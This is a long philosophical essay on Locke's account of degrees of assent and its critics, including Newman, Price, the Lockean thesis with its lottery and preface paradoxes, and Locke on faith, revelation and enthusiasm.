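Locke's last cause of error is harder to reconcile with the view that assent is involuntary. He says that some people have "the real probabilities" plainly laid before them and still suspend their assent or give it to the less probable opinion (IV.xx.7). They can do this because they judge by one of four wrong measures Locke lists, which makes the less probable opinion look more probable to them.

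Locke thinks doubtful principles can distort a person's judgment of probability. He imagines an intelligent Catholic who has absorbed from childhood the principle that the Church, or the pope, is infallible, and never hears anyone question it until he is forty or fifty. This man will believe that the bread of the Mass is flesh, though he sees that it is bread. The example is unfair to Catholic doctrine, which holds that the bread keeps its look and taste while its underlying substance changes, so what the man sees does not contradict his belief. But Locke is still right that when the man treats a principle as certain, whatever follows from it will seem more probable to him than any argument against it.

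People who hold a received hypothesis accept the facts but insist on explaining them in the old way. Locke's example is a professor who has taught a theory for forty years, after long study of Greek and Latin by candlelight. When a newcomer asks him to admit that the theory was a mistake, arguments only make him hold to it more firmly. Locke compares him to the traveller in the fable, who held his cloak tighter when the wind blew (IV.xx.11).

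Strong passions also distort judgment. If twenty witnesses tell a man in love that his mistress is unfaithful, Locke thinks the odds are ten to one that three kind words from her will outweigh them all (IV.xx.12). Locke insists that the understanding still naturally sides with whatever is more probable, but the lover avoids that conclusion by not examining the evidence fully. He can tell himself that the witnesses are jealous, or that she must have an explanation he has not heard, which are the two evasions Locke describes next.

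Locke thinks that authority, meaning the common opinion of one's friends, party or country, keeps more people in error than the other three measures together. He had already denied that such opinion is a ground of probability, and he adds that a man would do better to toss a coin than to rely on it (IV.xx.17).

A wrong principle is harder to distinguish from honest experience than Locke suggests. He calls agreement with one's own knowledge the "first and firmest ground of probability" (IV.xx.8), and the king of Siam relied on it when he refused to believe in ice. The Catholic and the king both reject a report because it conflicts with something they already believe. But the king had watched water all his life, while the Catholic accepted his principle before he could judge it. Locke therefore tells people to examine their principles rather than do without them.

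Locke's view of blame is less settled here. A child is not at fault for believing his nurse, but Locke expects the adult to examine what the nurse taught him. Yet he also says that custom rivets such beliefs in place "beyond all possibility of being pulled out again" (IV.xx.9). If that were literally true, the adult could not do what Locke expects. In the *Conduct* (§6), Locke says that grown people can improve their understanding, but only with more time and effort than they are usually willing to spend. On that view the adult is at fault, though his task is much harder than the gentleman's.

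Locke ends the chapter by saying that fewer people are in error than one would think. He claims that most members of religious parties, if questioned, would prove to have no opinion about the doctrines they defend. They are like common soldiers, who fight as their leaders direct without knowing the cause (IV.xx.18). Their fault lies in what they say and do rather than in believing too firmly, since they have no belief about the doctrines.

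### What the rule tells people to do

Scholars disagree about where the rule applies. In *Living by Reason*, Plantinga holds that people control their assent in matters of opinion, though not in matters of knowledge, and that they should exercise this control by following Locke's rule. On this view, a man who sees that rain is fairly likely ought to set his confidence at that level, much as a driver ought to keep to a speed limit.

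Locke's language often supports Plantinga's reading. He tells people to "proportion" their assent, and he condemns a "surplusage of assurance" as though the believer had added it. But the last pages of IV.xx do not fit that reading. Caesar's existence is a matter of opinion in Locke's sense, yet he says that no rational man can refuse to assent to it. Even in unclear cases, he describes only a power to suspend assent or end an inquiry. He never describes a person choosing a degree of confidence to match the strength of the evidence.

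Boespflug holds people responsible for how they inquire. They control how many reasons they collect and how carefully they weigh them, and he takes Locke's rule to recommend such practices, which tend to produce true beliefs. In a passage that Thébert quotes, Boespflug denies that we are "able to voluntarily cause our assent to match our evidence". This agrees closely with IV.xx.16, where Locke says that error can be a fault only because people can stop inquiring.

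The surplus of assurance in IV.xix.1 is harder to explain on Boespflug's reading. If assent always matches the probability that a person perceives, nobody should have a surplus. The most likely answer is that the surplus is measured against what the proofs warrant, not what the believer thinks they warrant. Self-interest would then work by making weak proofs look strong. Locke describes something like this in the *Conduct* (§33), where he says that interest and passion "dazzle" the mind's eye, and that "he that has a mind to believe has half assented already." He adds that a man who often argues for what he thinks false gradually loses the ability to tell true from false.

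Thébert thinks that Boespflug gives the will too small a part. She relies on the *Conduct*, which Locke first planned as a chapter of the Essay's fourth edition and set aside when it grew too large. In her view, people are responsible above all for their intellectual character, which determines how diligently they inquire, and so what they come to believe. The main virtue in this character is what Locke calls "indifferency", which means not wishing any particular opinion to be true before examining it, rather than not caring about the truth.

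People acquire this character through practice, as a dancer learns steps. They cannot produce a belief at will, but they can call up one idea and dismiss another. Someone who notices that his thoughts keep returning to a favourite opinion can deliberately consider a reason against it. This is difficult at first and gets easier with repetition, until he does it without deciding to. Locke recommends mathematics as training in following a long argument, though weighing probabilities takes further practice (§7).

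Thébert therefore sees the rule as a description of how a well-trained mind judges, and Locke's *Conduct* gives this reading good support. Locke says everyone agrees that assent should follow the evidence, yet "men are not the better for this rule" (§33). He also says that nobody acquires a skill by memorising rules (§4). He doesn't even expect his method to bring everyone's assent into proportion with the evidence, which he thinks is beyond human nature (§34). In his view, anyone who does not let his assent "go faster than his evidence" will be safe enough.

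Thébert partly concedes a problem with her account. People will train themselves to love truth only if they already love it somewhat, and she says that the first encouragement has to come from teachers and friends. Whether they get it is partly luck, so someone whom nobody encouraged may be less to blame for his prejudices than Locke's severe tone suggests.

Boespflug and Thébert disagree less than they seem to. Both deny that people can set their confidence directly, and both think people can affect it by what they do beforehand. Boespflug has the better account of IV.xx, which is about particular failures to inquire. Thébert explains why Locke also thought it worth telling people how to practise. She better explains the case of a man who inquires for hours but is so prejudiced that he learns nothing. He has not stopped inquiring, so his fault must lie in how he came to inquire so badly.

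### Does Locke show that people can obey?

*Freedom and obligation in Locke's account of belief* (British Journal for the History of Philosophy, 2020) argues that Locke wanted to stress that God has given people duties about their beliefs, not to defend a voluntary or an involuntary view of belief. On this reading, his account is consistent, but he can show that people are able to regulate their beliefs only by appealing to God's justice and omnipotence.

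Locke argues in *Essay* IV.xx.3 that people must be able to find the way to eternal happiness, because otherwise it would depend on where they were born. He reasons from "ought" to "can", holding that since a just God requires something of everyone, everyone must be able to do it. A reader without Locke's theology has no reason to accept this step, but could still consider the evidence from experience in the *Conduct*, such as the students who get stuck on a proof and, after practice, wonder what held them up. This evidence shows that many people can learn to reason better, but not that everyone can learn to reason well enough.

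The same article also replies to Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher who thinks that Locke's view of belief undermines his case for toleration. In the *Letter on Toleration*, Locke argues that rulers cannot make people believe by force, because belief does not depend on the will. But if people can choose what to examine, a ruler could punish them for reading the wrong books or skipping the right sermons, and in time their beliefs might change. Locke knew that governments can shape belief indirectly, since he describes rich men whose laws keep them from inquiry. A consistent Lockean therefore needs a further objection to such laws. IV.xx.4 contains one, which is that they take away the freedom to look for evidence that a person needs to do his duty.

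### Is assenting a separate act?

Another dispute is over whether forming a proposition and assenting to it are one act or two. It bears on whether a person could see how probable something is and still fail to believe it to that degree. Suppose someone thinks that gold dissolves in a certain acid. On a two-act account, he first forms that proposition and then assents to it. On a one-act account, he takes it to be true by joining the idea of gold with the idea of dissolving in that acid. The philosopher Peter Geach complained that the one-act account makes it impossible to explain "if" sentences, because someone can say "if gold dissolves in this, the ring is ruined" without believing that gold dissolves in it.

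*Locke on Knowledge and Judgement* (Li 2025) defends the one-act account. Locke defines a mental proposition as ideas that the mind puts together or separates while "perceiving, or judging of" their agreement (IV.v.5), so the definition includes the act of knowing or judging. Li concludes that, for Locke, the mind does not first form a proposition and then assent to it in a separate, later act.

The obvious difficulty for the one-act account is that people consider questions before they answer them. David Owen, another defender of the account, suggests that merely considering a proposition is the midpoint between assent and dissent. Maria van der Schaar objects that this would make knowledge a kind of judgment, whereas Locke keeps the two apart. Li accepts her objection and gives a simpler answer, that a person who asks whether matter can think puts the ideas of matter and thinking into a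 question, which is not a proposition. This works well for questions. For "if" sentences, Li borrows from medieval logicians the view that the parts of such sentences are not strictly propositions, but admits that Locke never discusses the subject and may not have known of this solution.

In *Locke and Port Royal on Affirmation, Negation*, Laurent Jaffro finds evidence both for and against the view that Locke treats forming a proposition and assenting to it as one act. Locke uses "affirmation" for both the joining of ideas and the speaker's assent, which suggests they are the same act. But he also allows that the mind can consider a proposition in many ways, which is hard to explain if forming it already means accepting it.

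Even if Li is right, perceiving a probability and assenting could still be separate acts. "The evidence makes it likely that the butler did it" and "the butler did it" are different propositions. Locke says that reason perceives "the probable connexion" between proofs in any argument to which it will "think assent due" (IV.xvii.2), which sounds like a step before assent. Someone could therefore accept that people form and believe a proposition in a single act, but hold that they weigh the evidence for it separately.

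If weighing the evidence and assenting to a proposition are one act, then finding a proposition very probable is the same as believing it firmly. The case of Anna, the shopkeeper who trusts her brother against her own appraisal of the evidence, would be impossible, as Stapleford's view also implies. People could break Locke's rule only by gathering or appraising evidence badly, and requiring them to match the firmness of their belief to the probability would add nothing. Boespflug could easily accept this, since he already holds that the duty concerns gathering and weighing evidence.

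If appraising the probability and assenting are two acts, Anna's case is possible, and people can fail to match their belief to the probability. (John Henry Newman later separated inference from assent too, but to deny that assent has degrees.) But the distinction does not give Anna the control that Plantinga's reading requires. Her assent might usually follow her appraisal automatically, and go wrong in this case because of her affection for her brother, without her choosing either. The rule would then be a standard for judging her belief, like a standard for good eyesight, which nobody can meet by deciding to. She could still try to correct her belief by going through the rota again or asking an impartial friend.

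## Whether belief comes in degrees

Anna's case and Locke's rule both assume that belief can be more or less firm. John Henry Newman denied this in *An Essay in Aid of a Grammar of Assent* (1870). He held that a person either assents to a proposition or does not, and that only the strength of the argument for it varies. If he is right, nobody can proportion assent to evidence as Locke's rule requires.

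Aquino and Gage (2022) report in *Newman and Locke on the Epistemic Scope of Certitude* that scholars count Locke among Newman's formative influences. Newman says he takes no pleasure in opposing a writer he respects so much.

### Newman's case

Newman uses "inference" to mean accepting a proposition because of reasons, and so only on condition that the reasons hold. He uses "assent" to mean accepting it without reserve. In *Assent considered as Unconditional*, the sixth chapter of his book, he argues that Locke's view makes assent redundant. If a farmer looks at the clouds and infers that rain is fairly likely, an assent that only repeats this adds nothing to the inference. Newman concludes that unless assent differs from inference, "the sooner we get rid of the word in philosophy the better".

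Newman then gives everyday examples of inference and assent occurring separately. People keep beliefs for decades after forgetting why they adopted them. They also lose beliefs while the old arguments still seem just as good, and Newman suspects that a change of age, company or fortune is often the reason. Some people see the answer to a complicated problem in a moment but take years to accept it. A mathematician who has checked a long calculation many times may still wait for a colleague to confirm it before accepting the result. The colleague's agreement does not help him see the proof any better, so he must already have had the inference and withheld only the assent.

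Newman also points out that good arguments sometimes do not move people at all. If assent came in degrees, people should assent a little to the conclusion of an argument that is good as far as it goes. Instead, Newman says, they put the whole burden of proof on the new conclusion and refuse it until they can accept it altogether. Their assent "either exists or does not exist", even as the proof grows.

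Newman has to explain why people nevertheless talk as if belief had degrees. He says that suspicion, conjecture and presumption are only weaker or stronger inferences. If someone who says it will probably rain is assenting to anything, he is assenting completely to the proposition that rain is probable. A half-assent is no more a kind of assent than a half-truth is a kind of truth. When people say they believe one thing more strongly than another, the difference lies in the feelings and images that accompany the belief. A man who has studied the documents of some recent event will talk about it more forcefully than about Caesar's assassination, though he is equally certain of both.

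Newman lists things that people believe without reserve but cannot demonstrate, such as that Great Britain is an island, that they had parents and that they will die. He thinks Locke's followers must withhold a tiny amount of assent from each of these, but he doubts that they do. In his view, they state the reservation for the sake of logic and remain as sure as everyone else.

Most of this evidence shows that assent and inference are different, but both could still have degrees. A house still has a temperature when it doesn't match the thermostat setting, and a belief that outlasts its reasons could likewise be firm or weak. Locke had already allowed for such beliefs when he let people rely on memory.

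Arguments that leave people unmoved are better evidence for Newman's view, but a small change in confidence is easy to miss. Suppose a man learns that his neighbour gets letters from abroad, and his confidence that the neighbour is a spy rises from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand. If asked, he would still truthfully say that he did not believe it.

One of Newman's examples counts against his view when we assign probabilities to it. A schoolboy's answer to a sum differs from his textbook's. Newman says that the boy's trust in the book does not fall by a certain number of degrees, because he goes on believing the book until someone proves it wrong. Suppose the book is right 99 times in 100 and the boy 7 times in 10, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the book is right about 97 per cent of the time, so the boy should trust it almost as much as before. But if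 he checks his work so carefully that he too is right 99 times in 100, the chance that the book is right falls to about a half, and he has good reason to suspect a misprint even though nobody has proved the book wrong.

### As firmly as if demonstrated

Newman also accuses Locke of breaking his own rule. Locke lets people hold some merely probable propositions as firmly as demonstrated ones (IV.xv.2), but the upper limit in IV.xix.1 exempts only self-evident propositions. If someone assents with firmness 1 to a proposition whose probability is 0.9999, the difference is a small amount of what Locke calls "surplusage of assurance".

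Newman calls this slovenly thinking, but he thinks Locke's exception is correct and his rule is wrong. In his account, human nature forced Locke to admit that people may be wholly sure of things they cannot demonstrate. Having admitted this about last winter's frost, Locke needs a reason to refuse it in many other cases, and Newman finds that Locke gives none.

H. H. Price defends Locke on most points in *Degrees of Assent* but concedes this one. He notes that Locke says only that people have no doubt about such propositions, not that they are entitled to have none. But Locke seems to see nothing wrong with their lack of doubt. Price guesses that Locke had not clearly separated what a proof establishes from what experience establishes.

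Locke's claim about action, which Price defends, seems safe. A woman who thinks it 0.999999 probable that a bridge will hold walks across it just as a woman who is certain does.

A remark in Price's later lecture *Traditional Occurrence Analysis (II)* suggests a further defence, though he does not use it for this purpose. He thinks confidence probably rises and falls "in small finite jerks", not continuously. If so, there may be no degree of confidence between complete sureness and, say, 0.99. Complete sureness would then be the closest a human mind could come to matching a probability of 0.9999. This would satisfy IV.xv.5 but not the upper limit in IV.xix.1, which would require the believer to drop to 0.99.

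### Price's reply

Price points out that if assent cannot have degrees, nobody can obey a rule about the degree it should have. Facts about how people assent therefore matter to a rule about how they ought to assent, even though it may seem that they cannot refute it. However, C. Stephen Dessain, whom Aquino and Gage quote, thought that Newman was not dealing with epistemology in the *Grammar* at all.

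Price therefore asks what Newman means when he calls inference conditional. A person who infers says "because the barometer has fallen, rain is likely", not "if it has fallen". Newman also needs inferences to be more or less conditional, and it makes little sense to say that one "if" sentence is more conditional than another. Price concludes that by "conditional" Newman means something like "attended with doubt", which does vary in degree.

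If this is right, Locke and Newman are describing the same state of mind in different terms. Given the same weather signs, Locke would say he had considerable confidence that tomorrow would be fine, and Newman would say he had some doubt of it. On a scale from 0 to 1, a confidence of 0.8 is a doubt of 0.2.

Price thinks that Newman focused on the doubt and overlooked how much people do with the confidence. A man who is fairly confident of a fine day looks at maps, fills the car with petrol and spends a little money on a new walking stick. He makes these plans provisionally, because he knows it may rain. He is relying on the proposition to some degree, and Price takes this partial reliance to be what Locke means by assent. If people could not rely on things partially, they would have to choose between suspending judgment, which would give them no guidance, and committing themselves totally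 without enough evidence to justify it.

*Are There Degrees of Assent?* (2004), a blog post defending Newman, replies that on his view the walker can assent without reserve to "it will probably be fine" and fill the tank on that basis, without half-assenting to "it will be fine". The post also distinguishes assent from commitment, since a person can simply accept that Great Britain is an island without being ready to stake his life on it.

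This is a good reply to Price, but it still leaves room for Locke's rule, which would now tell people which propositions about probability to accept. They should assent to "it will probably be fine" when the evidence makes fine weather probable, and to "it will almost certainly be fine" only when the evidence is much stronger. The rule is not empty, because people often break it.

The translation also becomes awkward when a person is unsure of the probability itself. A man may hesitate between 70 and 80 per cent and lean towards 80. He does not fully assent to either figure, but he seems to assent to one more than the other. Newman would have to say that the man fully assents to a further proposition, that 80 is the more likely figure, and if the man doubted that too, Newman would have to add another proposition about its probability.

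In the later lecture, Price divides assent into preference and confidence, which lets him agree with part of what Newman says. A person who assents prefers one answer to its rivals, and this preference does not come in degrees, just as a motorist at a fork cannot half-choose a road. But confidence in the chosen answer can be high or low. Price suggests that the element of choice may have led Newman to think that assent is all or nothing.

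Price also describes a state of mind that has no degrees. A man sees someone in the street with the reddish hair, build and blue overcoat of his friend Tom, greets him, and discovers that the person is a stranger. He had not weighed the evidence that it was Tom, and he felt no doubt because it never occurred to him that it might be anyone else. Many of Newman's examples seem to be like this, since few people become sure that they had parents by considering the alternatives. These examples show that people accept a great deal without question, but not that someone who does weigh evidence must be either wholly convinced or not convinced at all.

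*Newman and the Grammar of Assent* offers another way to reconcile Locke and Newman, by reading Newman as anticipating the modern distinction between belief and acceptance. A barrister who is only fairly confident that her client is innocent may still accept that he is, in the sense that she builds her whole case on it. Acceptance of this kind is all or nothing, but it is compatible with belief that comes in degrees. Newman would probably not have welcomed the comparison, because he says that assent excludes doubt, and the barrister can accept her client's innocence while doubting it.

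### The Lockean thesis

Philosophers now have separate terms for the two things Locke and Newman were arguing about. A credence is a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 to 1. An outright belief is simply a belief, such as the belief that the shop is shut. In the early 1990s Richard Foley proposed that to believe something outright is just to be confident enough that it is true. He drew from this the Lockean thesis, that it is rational to believe a proposition outright exactly when it is rational to have a sufficiently high credence in it.

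The name comes from what Silva (2024), in *The Lockean Thesis*, calls Locke's "suggestive remarks" in Book IV. Philosophers agree that the credence needed for belief lies somewhere between 0.5 and 1, but they disagree about where, and about whether it stays the same in every context. Someone might believe that the last train leaves at eleven when she is chatting idly, but stop believing it when she has to catch that train, even though her credence is the same.

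The thesis allows a reply to Newman's claim that there is nothing between assenting and not assenting. In *On Believing and Being Convinced*, also from 2024, Silva points out that a juror can become slightly less convinced of a man's guilt and still be convinced of it. He compares this to a wet shirt that dries a little but is still wet. Wetness comes in degrees, even though a shirt either counts as wet or does not.

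Locke never mentions a threshold, and he lists "belief" as one of several degrees of assent in IV.xvi.9. He comes closest to the thesis in IV.xv.5, where he tells the mind to "reject or receive" a proposition and how firmly to do so. This suggests that a person should receive a proposition as true as soon as the evidence favours it at all, and hold it as firmly as the evidence warrants.

If that is a threshold, it lies just above one half, lower than most people would put it. Someone who thinks a horse has a 51 per cent chance of winning would not normally say he believes it will win. Locke could call this state a guess and still count it as weak assent. The idea that belief begins at some high point on the scale comes from Foley.

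### The lottery

The Lockean thesis faces a paradox that the philosopher Henry Kyburg made famous. Suppose that a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, and that the threshold for belief is 0.99. The probability that the first ticket will lose is 0.999, so a person who knows the odds ought to believe that it will lose. The same is true of every other ticket.

Conjunction closure is the principle that whenever it is rational to believe each of two propositions, it is also rational to believe both together. If this principle holds, the person can rationally keep joining her beliefs about single tickets until she believes that all 1,000 will lose, even though she knows that one will win.

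A higher threshold does not help. In a lottery with n tickets, each ticket loses with probability 1 − 1/n, which is above a threshold t whenever

n > 1/(1 − t).

A threshold of 0.99 fails once there are 101 tickets, and a threshold of 0.9999 fails once there are 10,001. Only a threshold of 1 avoids the problem for any number of tickets.

The calculation also shows where conjunction closure fails. The probability that the first k tickets will all lose is 1 − k/1,000, which is 0.991 for nine tickets and 0.989 for eleven. On the Lockean thesis, the person should therefore believe that the first nine will all lose but not that the first eleven will.

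If the threshold for belief is just above one half, the same problem can arise with only three possibilities. Suppose one of three clerks stole a letter, and their probabilities of guilt are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Each clerk is innocent with a probability of at least 0.6, so an investigator should believe that each is innocent, even though she knows that one of them is guilty.

The principle of proportionality does not lead to this contradiction. Under it, the investigator should be 0.6 sure that the first clerk is innocent, 0.7 sure of each of the others, and certain that not all three are. She can do all of this at once. The contradiction arises only when she turns each degree of confidence into an outright belief and joins the beliefs together. A defender of Locke's principle can therefore treat the lottery as a problem for the Lockean thesis rather than for the principle itself.

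### The preface

Some people say that nobody should believe, before the draw, that a particular lottery ticket will lose. The logician David Makinson's preface paradox is harder to dismiss because it involves ordinary beliefs. An author has checked every statement in her book and believes each one, but admits in the preface that the book must contain some mistakes.

Silva imagines a person with 1,000 independent memories of what he did last year, each of them well supported. Suppose that he is 0.995 confident of each. This is above the threshold of 0.99, so he should believe every one of them. The probability that they are all true is

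0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007.

He should therefore be about 0.993 confident that at least one of the memories is false, and believe that too. If he also combines his beliefs, he will believe both that all 1,000 memories are true and that at least one is false.

The lottery paradox makes people wonder whether high confidence is enough for belief. They also doubt that belief requires high confidence because of the preface paradox, where anyone who accepts conjunction closure has to say that the preface's writer may rationally believe something with less than a 1 per cent chance of being true.

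### Giving up closure

The most common response to both paradoxes is to drop conjunction closure, because small risks of error add up. In Silva's example, twelve independent claims, each with a probability of 0.9, have a probability of only about 0.28 of all being true. It is hard to see why anyone should believe a conjunction that is much more likely false than true.

David Christensen argues for this response in *Putting Logic in its Place* (reviewed in Talbott 2005). He imagines a historian who knows that every earlier book in his field contains errors and that he is a less careful scholar than his rivals. A society offers a large prize for any history book in which nobody finds an error within a year. If the historian had to believe everything that follows from his beliefs, he would have to believe that his own book had no errors and would therefore win the prize. He might then turn down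 a good deal on a used car because he expected to be able to afford his dream car soon.

Closure seems attractive because people reason from several premises to a conclusion. Christensen answers that logic governs this reasoning through degrees of confidence. A person should be at least as confident of a conclusion as she is that all the premises are true. If she is 0.95 sure of each of two premises, the chance that at least one is false is no more than 0.1, so she should be at least 0.9 sure of anything that follows from both. With a thousand premises, as in the historian's case, even very small doubts about each can add up to nearly complete doubt that all are true.

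Talbott objects that Christensen's ideal is as far beyond human powers as the one Christensen rejects. It requires a rational person to be certain of every logical truth, and so to know the trillionth digit of pi without looking it up or running a computer program. A sensible person who has not checked would give each of the ten digits the same credence. Talbott also says that Andrew Wiles, whose first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained an error, would have been irrational to be certain of his corrected proof at once.

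Locke's version of the rule handles these cases better because it ties probability to the proofs a particular person has. A man who has never worked out the digits of pi has no proof that the trillionth digit is a 2, so Locke would not ask him to be sure of it.

### Keeping closure

A philosopher who wants to keep closure can raise the threshold to 1, so that only complete confidence counts as belief. Confidence of 0.999 that a given ticket will lose then falls short of belief, and the paradox disappears. This is close to Newman's view that assent excludes doubt. But someone completely confident that his car is where he left it should be willing to bet his house against a penny on it, and few people have that much confidence about where their car is.

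Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory keeps a threshold below 1 but also requires a believed hypothesis to be stable. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025), which develops the theory, defines a hypothesis as stable if its probability stays above the threshold given any new evidence that does not logically rule it out. The belief that the first ticket will lose is not stable. If the person learned that the winner was either the first ticket or the second, the probability that the first would lose would fall from 0.999 to 0.5. She should therefore not believe of any single ticket that it will lose.

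A belief can still pass the test without being certain. Suppose the probability that the first clerk stole the letter is 0.9, and the probabilities for the other two are 0.06 and 0.04. Evidence that leaves the first clerk's guilt possible can only rule out one or both of the others, which makes his guilt more likely. With a threshold of 0.8, the investigator may believe outright that the first clerk did it.

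Whether her belief is stable, however, depends on how finely she divides the possibilities. Suppose that the first clerk could have hidden the letter in any of twenty drawers, each with a probability of 0.045. If she learned that either he had hidden it in the seventh drawer or another clerk had taken it, the probability of his guilt would fall to 0.045/0.145, or about 0.31. Her belief in his guilt is now unstable, though she has only divided the possibilities more finely. This seems a serious drawback of preserving closure in this way, since it makes a rational belief depend on details that have little to do with the evidence for it.

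*On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) stays closer to Foley's simple threshold. It covers sets of beliefs that satisfy the Lockean thesis and contain everything that follows from them, and how a person should revise such a set while changing as little as possible. In the earlier example, the clerk has a 0.9 probability of being the thief. With a threshold of 0.8, the investigator should believe exactly those propositions that are true if the clerk is the thief, and these never contradict one another.

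### Confidence without belief

Other philosophers reject the Lockean thesis because they think that a person can be very confident of something without believing it. In *On Believing and Being Convinced*, Silva describes Sam, who knows that his lottery ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing. Sam does not say that it will lose, throw it away, or treat its losing as settled when he makes plans. Silva concludes that Sam does not believe that it will lose. On Silva's view, people believe something when they are sufficiently convinced of it, and being convinced is a matter of how strongly they are disposed to rely on it, which is a separate scale from confidence.

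*Doxastic Gradualism Without Credences* separates the two even further by defining confidence as a metacognitive feeling, a feeling a person has about his own thinking. Newman had suggested something similar when he attributed the apparent strength of some beliefs to the emotions that accompany them. On this view, Locke's rule could still apply to the feeling, which can be stronger than the evidence warrants, as Locke thought it was in people who claimed private revelations.

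Silva's account of conviction closely resembles Price's account of assent as partial reliance, but Price's can explain some of Sam's behaviour without separating conviction from confidence. If the prize is £1,000, a ticket with one chance in a thousand of winning is worth about £1. A man who relied on its losing to a degree of 0.999, which is very high but short of certainty, should therefore keep it rather than throw it away, though he would gladly sell it for £5.

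However, partial reliance does not explain what Sam is willing to say. If he reads in a newspaper that his football team lost, he will tell a friend flatly that they lost, even if the paper gets one score in 500 wrong. He will not say flatly that his ticket will lose, though that is more probable. Any confidence threshold low enough to allow the first belief would also allow the second.

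## Faith, revelation and miracles

Locke most wanted people to match belief to evidence in religion, where he thought they did it worst. James Tyrrell, a friend who attended the meeting that led to the Essay, wrote in his copy of the book that the discussion had been about morality and revealed religion.

### How firm faith can be

In IV.xviii of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke separates reason from faith. Reason discovers what is certain or probable from ideas that people get through their senses and by attending to their own minds. Faith is assent to a proposition "upon the credit of the proposer, as coming from God". Revelation is therefore a kind of testimony, and God is the best witness because he neither makes mistakes nor lies. Locke says that faith leaves no more room for doubt than knowledge does (IV.xvi.14).

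In the same section of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke adds that a believer must be sure that the message came from God and that she understands it correctly. If she has only probable evidence on either point, her assent can be no stronger than that evidence supports. Without these conditions, religion would be exempt from the principle of proportionality.

In modern notation, let R be the claim that God revealed A and meant by it what the believer takes him to have meant. If R is true, so is A, and therefore

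p(A) = p(R) + p(not-R) × p(A given not-R).

Suppose a reader is 0.9 sure that a book of the Bible came from God and, if it did, 0.8 sure that one of its verses predicts a bodily resurrection. Then p(R) is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If she would give the resurrection a probability of only 0.05 without the verse, p(A) is 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.05, or about 0.73. Locke's limit is almost exactly right for a doctrine that has hardly any support apart from revelation.

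Locke calls what God puts directly into someone's mind original revelation, and what that person passes on in words traditional revelation. Most believers have only the second. Nobody, he says, is as sure of the flood as Noah, who saw it. A reader can see that the story is in a book, but she is less sure that Moses wrote the book than if she had watched him write it, and less sure still that God inspired him.

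Words also limit what a prophet can pass on, because they can only call up ideas the hearers already have. St Paul, who described being caught up into heaven, could tell others only that it held things no eye had seen. Locke compares this to explaining colour to a man born blind.

### When revelation and reason conflict

Locke distinguishes propositions that accord with reason, such as that God exists, from those contrary to reason, such as that there is more than one God. He calls others "above reason" because people cannot show them to be true or probable using their natural faculties (IV.xvii.23 of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*). His examples are the revolt of the angels and the resurrection of the dead.

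Locke argues that nobody should accept a supposed revelation that contradicts what they know. His example is the claim that one body is in two distant places at once, which may refer to the Catholic doctrine that Christ's body is present on many altars. He argues that we are more certain that this claim is false than we can ever be that God said otherwise, or that we have understood the words properly.

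When reason offers only a probability, however, Locke says that revelation "must carry it against the probable conjectures of reason" (IV.xviii.8). Weinberg, in *Locke's Natural and Religious Epistemology*, takes this to mean that ordinary experience has no bearing on a doctrine above reason, so only evidence about whether God revealed it counts. Rockwood, in *Locke on Reason, Revelation, and Miracles*, thinks the believer still has to weigh ordinary experience against the evidence that God revealed the doctrine, and should accept it if it is more probable that God revealed it than that it is false.

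Rockwood's reading fits the rule better, but the two probabilities are not independent. Any reason to think A false is also a reason to think that God did not reveal it. Suppose a preacher says God has told him that a city will burn on Friday. If a listener would otherwise give such a fire a probability of 1 in 1,000, her starting probability that God foretold it can be no higher. Even if the preacher then produces a sign that is 500 times more likely if the message is genuine than if it is not, the probability that the message is genuine rises to about one in three at most.

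Weinberg's reading is easier to defend for the revolt of the angels than for the resurrection, because nobody has any experience of angels, while people have a great deal of experience of the dead not coming back to life. Locke's discussion of miracles raises the same question of whether such experience counts against something God intends to do.

### The inner light

Enthusiasts thought they did not need evidence that God had spoken to them, because they could feel it. Locke was already criticising this view in his journal in 1682. Anstey argues in *Locke, the Quakers and Enthusiasm* that the chapter Locke added to the Essay in 1700 was aimed at the Quakers. In a 1671 draft, Locke wrote that it is useless to bring probable reasons against the doctrines of "a Quaker" who believes his teacher is inspired. The published Essay has nearly the same sentence, with "an Enthusiast" in place of "a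 Quaker". Locke had meanwhile befriended a Quaker, Benjamin Furly, and finished the book in Furly's house in Rotterdam, which may be why he changed the word.

Thomas Lennon suggests instead that Locke's target was the followers of Descartes, and Nicholas Jolley suggests the Puritans in general. Anstey's case seems the strongest, because Locke's 1687 notes on Robert Barclay, the leading Quaker theologian, already contain much of the later argument.

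Barclay's position was more careful than Locke's chapter suggests. In a passage that Boespflug and Pasnau quote, he says that inward revelation never contradicts Scripture or sound reason. But he denies that people should test it against either, because it is "evident and clear of itself", like the basic principles of logic.

In IV.xix.10–11 of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke asks what the enthusiast sees. If he sees that a proposition is true, as one sees that a theorem of Euclid's is true, he has ordinary knowledge and needs no revelation. If he says he sees that God put the proposition in his mind, he needs some sign that it was God and not another spirit or his own imagination. He can offer only the strength of his belief, so he takes the proposition for a revelation because he firmly believes it, and believes it because he takes it for a revelation.

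Locke adds that people can be as sure of false beliefs as of true ones. St Paul was sure he was doing right when he persecuted the Christians. Zealots in opposing parties are equally sure of themselves, and if their confidence proved that God had spoken to them, God would have revealed contradictory things.

Locke concludes that strength of persuasion is "no evidence at all" that a persuasion is right. Rockwood thinks this goes too far, and that religious experience can be some evidence of revelation. Disagreement among zealots does not refute him. If ten people hold ten incompatible doctrines with equal conviction, at most one of them is right, so conviction of that kind is right at most one time in ten. That is far too low a rate to make anyone sure, but if a doctrine had a probability of only 1 in 1,000 beforehand, raising it to 1 in 10 would be a large increase. The disagreement shows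 that enthusiasts are much too confident, which is all the principle of proportionality requires, but not that their experience is no evidence.

Locke accepts that God can speak to people directly, but he holds that they must still use their judgment, since "God when he makes the prophet does not unmake the man" (IV.xix.14). Even the prophets wanted outward signs. Moses saw a bush burn without being consumed and heard a voice from it, yet he did not think this enough to send him to Pharaoh until God turned his rod into a serpent. Gideon, whom an angel sent to free Israel, also asked for a sign. Weinberg finds in such cases a pattern that runs through all of Locke's theory of knowledge and belief. Someone assents on good initial evidence, reflection raises a doubt, and further evidence either supports the assent or removes it.

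A person also runs no risk in accepting an inspiration that agrees with reason or Scripture, even without a sign and even though it might not be a revelation (IV.xix.16). But this leaves open why he should trust Scripture.

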